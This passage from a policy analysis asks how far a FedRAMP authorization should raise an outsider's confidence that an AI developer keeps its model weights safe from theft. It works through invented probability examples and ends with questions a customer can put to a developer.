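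FedRAMP is stronger than the draft in one respect, because it requires a Class D provider to have an independent assessor. The draft lets a company's own chief security officer accredit its secure buildings, so a company's claim to meet the draft's building standards could rest entirely on its own judgment. The draft raises the question of whether this kind of self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

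Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but the task force notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement doesn't show that either company meets SL5. The task force wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

### What Class D contributes

Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 also requires "most controls from existing high-security baselines", which counts in favor of the controls that FedRAMP requires. Interlocking doors won't help a developer that forgets to close former employees' accounts, and limiting how fast data can leave one enclave is useless if nobody knows where the other copies are. A developer that has properly met Class D on a system holding weights has therefore done work that even the most demanding standard would require.

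The developer isn't necessarily most of the way to SL5, because the missing measures are the ones that Thiergart and colleagues added with the strongest attackers in mind. Class D alone might make little difference against those attackers. Strong logins and prompt repairs may still be most of what a developer needs against amateurs and opportunistic hackers, who are much more common.

### Can Class D be converted into a security level?

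The SL5 draft doesn't include a conversion from Class D to a security level such as SL3. Thiergart and colleagues plan to publish a detailed mapping in a later version, starting from Impact Level 6, a Defense Department standard that incorporates FedRAMP High and adds requirements. Until someone publishes and justifies a mapping, there is no basis for claiming an exact equivalence.

Even a careful mapping might not assign a single level to Class D, because two developers could both hold it and satisfy the same list of controls, yet stop very different attackers. One might let a single program read the weights, limit outgoing data and pay skilled testers to attempt a theft. The other might give forty engineers access, scan outgoing messages only for personal data and tell its testers to concentrate on agency files. A mapping could more reasonably show which controls each level requires and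 which settings a developer would have to choose.

Experts still consider much of the groundwork unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and elsewhere. Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies ranked seventh of the ten most important priorities, just ahead of tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights. Specifications for testers who imitate top-tier attackers ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Some authors work for Irregular, which sells this kind of testing and auditing, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for that bias. The rankings are stronger evidence that the field lacks agreed tests than they are a guide to which test to buy first.

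### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST could fill in some of the blanks itself. In an August 2025 concept paper, it proposed a series of SP 800-53 overlays for securing AI systems. Four of the proposed use cases covered organizations that use or adapt AI, including AI agents, and one covered AI developers.

The overlay for developers is the natural place for rules about weights. To help prevent theft, it would have to name weights as information to keep confidential, as BIS did, and apply to research systems as well as customer-facing services. NIST could also help by stating which attackers the settings should stop. An overlay for an agency that uses a chatbot would probably do less, because the agency controls its own accounts and data but not the computers where the developer keeps the model.

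FedRAMP would still have to adopt an overlay before a certification could be evidence that a provider had followed it. Adopting one would conflict with FedRAMP's 2026 decision to leave most settings to providers. An agency that runs a model on its own computers could apply the overlay to its copy of the weights without waiting for FedRAMP, because it chooses and tailors the controls for its own systems.

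## How much should an authorization change an estimate of weight security?

An authorization can be useful evidence about the security of model weights, even though nobody in the process vouches for how well the weights are protected. The authorized service may hold a copy of the weights, and the developer may protect its central weight store with the same safeguards as that service. Passing an outside assessment also shows that the developer has some ability to run a security program. The strength of this evidence depends on facts that a customer has to look up or ask for.

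### A copy inside the service

Tarn's assessors examined one system that holds the weights, its government service. Their assessment is evidence about weight security only if the copy of the weights is inside the assessed service and the controls there limit who can read the weights file as well as who can read agencies' prompts.

An outsider can often check where the copy is. FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026) requires providers to publish a list of the services a certification covers, complete enough for a potential customer to tell what is included without seeing the private package. If Tarn's list includes the API customers use to reach the model, the model presumably runs inside the assessed service.

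Some AI products instead send each prompt to a model in another company's cloud. The FedRAMP Marketplace now has a tab that can show this. According to FedRAMP, it lists the outside resources a service relies on, how the provider uses each one, and whether each is FedRAMP-certified. If a cloud host runs the model, the copy of the weights is on the host's computers, and the customer should look at the host's assessment instead of the vendor's.

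It is harder to find out who can read the file. Tarn's choices about access are in its private package, so an outsider has to ask.

### Safeguards that the whole company shares

Tarn could use one login system for all its employees, vet everyone the same way and have one team watch all its networks for intruders. The login system would then be in scope. If the assessors found a flaw in it and Tarn fixed it, the central weight store would become safer too, even if the assessors didn't know the store existed.

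This works only if Tarn is equally strict in both places. It might make the government service's administrators log in with a physical security key but let researchers use the same system with just a password.

An authorization should also change the estimate less the more a developer isolates its government service, because an assessment of that service then reveals less about the rest of the company. Isolation does protect agencies, as it did when an intruder got into Okta's main support system but not the one for its High customers. But the tighter access rules on OpenAI's FedRAMP versions, for instance, reveal little about its ordinary ones. For the same reason, a Moderate certification for Claude Enterprise, which shares Anthropic's commercial infrastructure, might reveal more about how Anthropic handles its weights than the High label on Claude for Government does.

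Commercial audits can help an outsider find out which safeguards a vendor's government service shares with its other systems. OpenAI says that independent auditors assess ChatGPT Enterprise and the ordinary OpenAI API against SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Anthropic provides its SOC 2 reports through an online portal. Under a nondisclosure agreement, it also offers an outside attestation for Claude Enterprise based on NIST SP 800-171, a standard for organizations that hold sensitive government information. A customer could ask whether the government service uses the same login system and monitoring team that these reports cover. The customer would still need to ask about research computers, because OpenAI's public list is organized by product and has no entry for them.

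### A company that can pass an assessment

An assessment takes a lot of organized work. OpenAI says its security and engineering teams implemented FedRAMP's security indicators, collected and validated evidence, and went through cycles of review. A developer that didn't know which servers it owned would struggle to do this. If a developer can do this work for a government service, it can probably do the same for a weight store, if it wants to.

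An authorization is good evidence of a developer's abilities only if the developer did most of the work itself. Companies that use Palantir's FedStart, as Anthropic does for Claude for Government, inherit the controls of Palantir's environment. On AWS Marketplace, Palantir promises that they can avoid "an onerous and expensive accreditation process" and get an ATO in months or even weeks instead of years. This is sensible for agencies, since Palantir's controls still protect them, but a developer that inherits those controls has shown less about its own abilities.

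The assessment also has to be hard enough that badly run companies fail it or give up. FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High with most of its services unexamined, which is a reason to doubt that it is. A Rev5 assessment covers one point in time, according to FedRAMP, whereas a 20x provider has to show that it can keep validating its security. A 20x certification may therefore be better evidence of a working security program than a Rev5 certification of a higher class.

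The Marketplace entry names the company that went through the process. It also lists FedRAMP's dated actions, including any corrective action plan, and its status line now shows when a certified service is still fixing problems that FedRAMP has raised. Several years with no such problems on record are somewhat better evidence than a certification from last month. But a theft that FedRAMP never acted on wouldn't appear in this history.

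Customers also need to know whether the people who secured the government service have any say over the research network. They can't learn this from the Marketplace, but a developer could easily tell them.

### Four copies of the same weights

Even a large improvement to one copy may do little for the weights as a whole. Suppose Tarn keeps its weights in four places, each with some chance that a thief will copy them within a year. Preparing for FedRAMP leads Tarn to improve its government service, which cuts the risk there from 5 percent to 1 percent. All the numbers are invented:

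| Copy | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Central weight store | 2% | 2% |
| Government service | 5% | 1% |
| Commercial service | 5% | 5% |
| Research workstations | 10% | 10% |
| **At least one copy stolen** | **20.4%** | **17.0%** |

To get the bottom row, multiply the chances that each copy stays safe, then subtract the result from one. This assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that a theft from one place makes a theft from another neither more nor less likely:

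Before: 1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.204

After: 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.170

Tarn has removed four-fifths of the risk to its government copy but only about a sixth of the total risk. Even if it made that copy impossible to steal, the total risk would still be 16.2 percent. If it had instead cut the risk to the workstations by four-fifths, from 10 percent to 2 percent, the total would have fallen to 13.3 percent.

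Improvements to shared safeguards reduce the total risk much more. If a better login system halved all four of the original risks, the total would drop from 20.4 percent to 10.6 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the improvements Tarn made for FedRAMP apply to the whole company or only to the government service.

Real risks are unlikely to be independent. A thief who takes over a shared login system might reach every copy at once, and a foreign intelligence service that takes an interest in Tarn would raise the risk to all four in the same year. When thefts tend to happen together, fewer years have any theft, so the total risk is lower than 20.4 percent. In the extreme case, any thief who could take one of the better-guarded copies could also take one from a workstation. The total would then be 10 percent, the risk to the workstations, and improving the government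 service wouldn't reduce it. At the other extreme, if two copies never went missing in the same year, the risks would add up to 22 percent, and the improvement would bring the total down to 18 percent.

Correlation can also make an assessment more informative. If the risks are correlated because Tarn protects every copy in the same way, finding that one copy is well guarded is a good reason to think the others are too. Improving only the government copy may do less to protect the weights in that case, but a customer learns more about the other copies from how well Tarn guards it.

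Real developers may keep copies of their weights in more than four places, and some of those copies may be in other companies' data centers. OpenAI, for example, has its own FedRAMP products, but it also offers agencies a version of ChatGPT that they host themselves on Microsoft's Azure cloud and access to its models through Amazon's government cloud.

### How far should the estimate move?

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating an estimate with new evidence. The update depends on how much more often that evidence turns up when a claim is true than when it is false.

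Take 1,000 imaginary developers, and suppose that 300 of them could keep their weights safe from a particular attacker, say a cybercrime group. Before learning anything else about one of these developers, an outsider should think there is a 30 percent chance that it is secure. Now suppose that 80 percent of the secure developers hold an authorization, and so do 60 percent of the insecure ones. That makes 240 secure developers with an authorization and 420 insecure ones:

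P(secure | authorized) = 240 / (240 + 420) ≈ 36%

An outsider who learns that a developer has an authorization should therefore raise the estimate from 30 percent to about 36 percent. Compare that with a test in which skilled people try to steal the weights. If 80 percent of the secure developers would pass it but only 10 percent of the insecure ones would, the estimate changes much more:

| Evidence | Secure developers with it | Insecure developers with it | Chance that a developer with it is secure |
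|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| An authorization | 240 | 420 | 36% |
| Passing a test aimed at the weights | 240 | 70 | 77% |

Secure developers are as likely to pass the test as to get an authorization. Passing the test is much stronger evidence of security because insecure developers rarely do, while most of them can get an authorization.

These percentages are also invented, and details about the authorization should change them. If it belongs to the company that hosts the model, secure and insecure developers might be equally likely to use an authorized host, and the estimate would go back to 30 percent. The developer might instead have earned it for a service that shares its login system and monitoring with the weight store. If 80 percent of secure developers had such an authorization but only 40 percent of insecure ones did, the estimate would rise to 46 percent.

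The estimate also depends on the attacker. If only 2 percent of developers could stop a leading intelligence service, and the original percentages for authorization still applied, an authorization would raise the estimate from 2 percent to about 2.6 percent. The actual increase might be smaller, because the few developers that could stop such an attacker would need defenses that FedRAMP doesn't require.

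An outsider can also easily count the same evidence twice. Large, well-audited companies are more likely to have a FedRAMP certification, so an outsider who has already raised the estimate because a developer is large and has passed a SOC 2 audit should raise it less for the certification. A Class A certification earned with that same SOC 2 report may add almost no new evidence.

### Developers that never applied

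In the example above, 340 of the 1,000 developers have no authorization, and only 60 of those are secure. Learning that a developer had none would lower the estimate from 30 percent to about 18 percent, a bigger change than the rise to 36 percent. But the 18 percent figure depends on the assumption that most developers without an authorization tried to get one and failed.

Many never try, because companies seek FedRAMP certification to sell to the government. When ChatGPT reached an earlier stage of the process, FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use* described it as a hurdle OpenAI had cleared on the way to direct federal sales. A company with no such plans can't apply even if it wants the label. Every applicant needs a listing, and FedRAMP's *Marketplace Listing* (2026) requires providers seeking one to show that agencies are meant to use their product, either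 directly or as part of another service. FedRAMP rejects products that private companies want only in order to meet some other requirement.

The absence of an authorization matters less when fewer developers apply. Suppose half of the developers never apply, for reasons unrelated to security. The share with an authorization falls to 40 percent of the secure developers and 30 percent of the insecure ones. A developer with an authorization still has a 36 percent chance of being secure, because secure developers are still a third more likely to hold one. But the estimate for a developer without one is now 27 percent, close to the original 30.

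Companies that want federal customers can reach them through another company's authorization. FedScoop reported that Anthropic was interested in its own FedRAMP authorization but was meanwhile offering Claude through Palantir's authorization. The FedRAMP entry for Anthropic's own application now shows no authorizations, which reflects that business decision and its timing more than how well the company guards its weights.

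OpenAI's lead is also partly due to FedRAMP's choices. ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the program's list of priority AI services. Providers with priority got extra help from FedRAMP before and after applying, and could submit outside the usual window.

A developer that kept its best model for its own researchers and sold nothing to agencies would have no reason to seek a certification. Its weights might still be safer than anyone else's, because it wouldn't need to run copies for customers.

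The absence of an authorization is more informative if the developer applied and failed, or had its certification revoked for security reasons. Customers need to know the reason before drawing a conclusion, since companies also give up because the process costs too much. FedRAMP removes a listing if the provider hasn't scheduled an assessment for Class B or above within two years, but a provider can miss that deadline just because it lost interest in federal customers.

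### Questions for a developer that cites an authorization

A customer can find some of the relevant facts in the Marketplace or on the provider's website. The rest are in the certification package or known only to the developer:

| Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| Which service does it cover? | Public: the Marketplace entry and the provider's list of services |
| Which class is it? | Public: the Marketplace entry, along with the type and path |
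| Whose assessment was it? | Public: the certified company and its assessor |
| Which copies of the weights are in scope? | Restricted package, though the public list of services offers clues |
| Which weaknesses has the provider accepted? | Restricted reports to agencies |
| Has anyone tested whether the weights could be copied? | Restricted package, if anyone did so as part of the assessment |

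The authorization should cover the service and model version the customer plans to use. For example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) named only two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku.

The FedRAMP Marketplace entry for *Palantir Federal Cloud Service* covers Claude for Government. It shows a Class D certification of the Rev5 type, which Palantir has held since November 2024. FedRAMP no longer names the authorizing agency on product pages, so a customer may have to ask which official first accepted the risk.

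Some of the public information will take a while to appear. Newly certified 20x services must publish their list of services and name their current assessor right away. Older 20x services have until at least January 2027, and older Rev5 services have until August 2027, with a grace period until February 2028.

FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires providers to supply a report every three months that includes accepted weaknesses. The report goes to "all necessary parties", which always include FedRAMP and the agencies that use the service. Providers may add others by agreement and are encouraged to include potential agency customers. Journalists, researchers and ordinary business customers have no right to see it.

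Agency staff don't have an unconditional right to the full package either. For packages still in the government's repository, FedRAMP requires a .gov or .mil email address and a form signed by the agency's authorizing official. Providers are moving their packages to websites they control, called trust centers, and must finish by August 2027. They can then deny access to an agency they don't want as a customer, as long as they notify FedRAMP within five business days.

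Even an official with full access may not find every answer, because FedRAMP advises providers to leave out details that would help an attacker. In its example, a provider can say that backup login credentials are in a fire-rated safe with limited access, but shouldn't say that the safe is in the chief executive's office. Tarn could describe its weight store at the level of detail FedRAMP recommends, for instance by stating how many people can read the file and whether two of them must approve a copy.

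Tarn could also publish those answers. FedRAMP lets providers publish any part of a package if they judge that doing so is unlikely to harm the service. A developer may have good reasons to keep its answers secret, but it can't say that FedRAMP forbids sharing them.

The question about testing is the most useful of the six. A developer may answer only that outside experts test its security every year. A customer should then ask who the testers were, how long they had, which copies of the weights they tried to steal and whether they succeeded.
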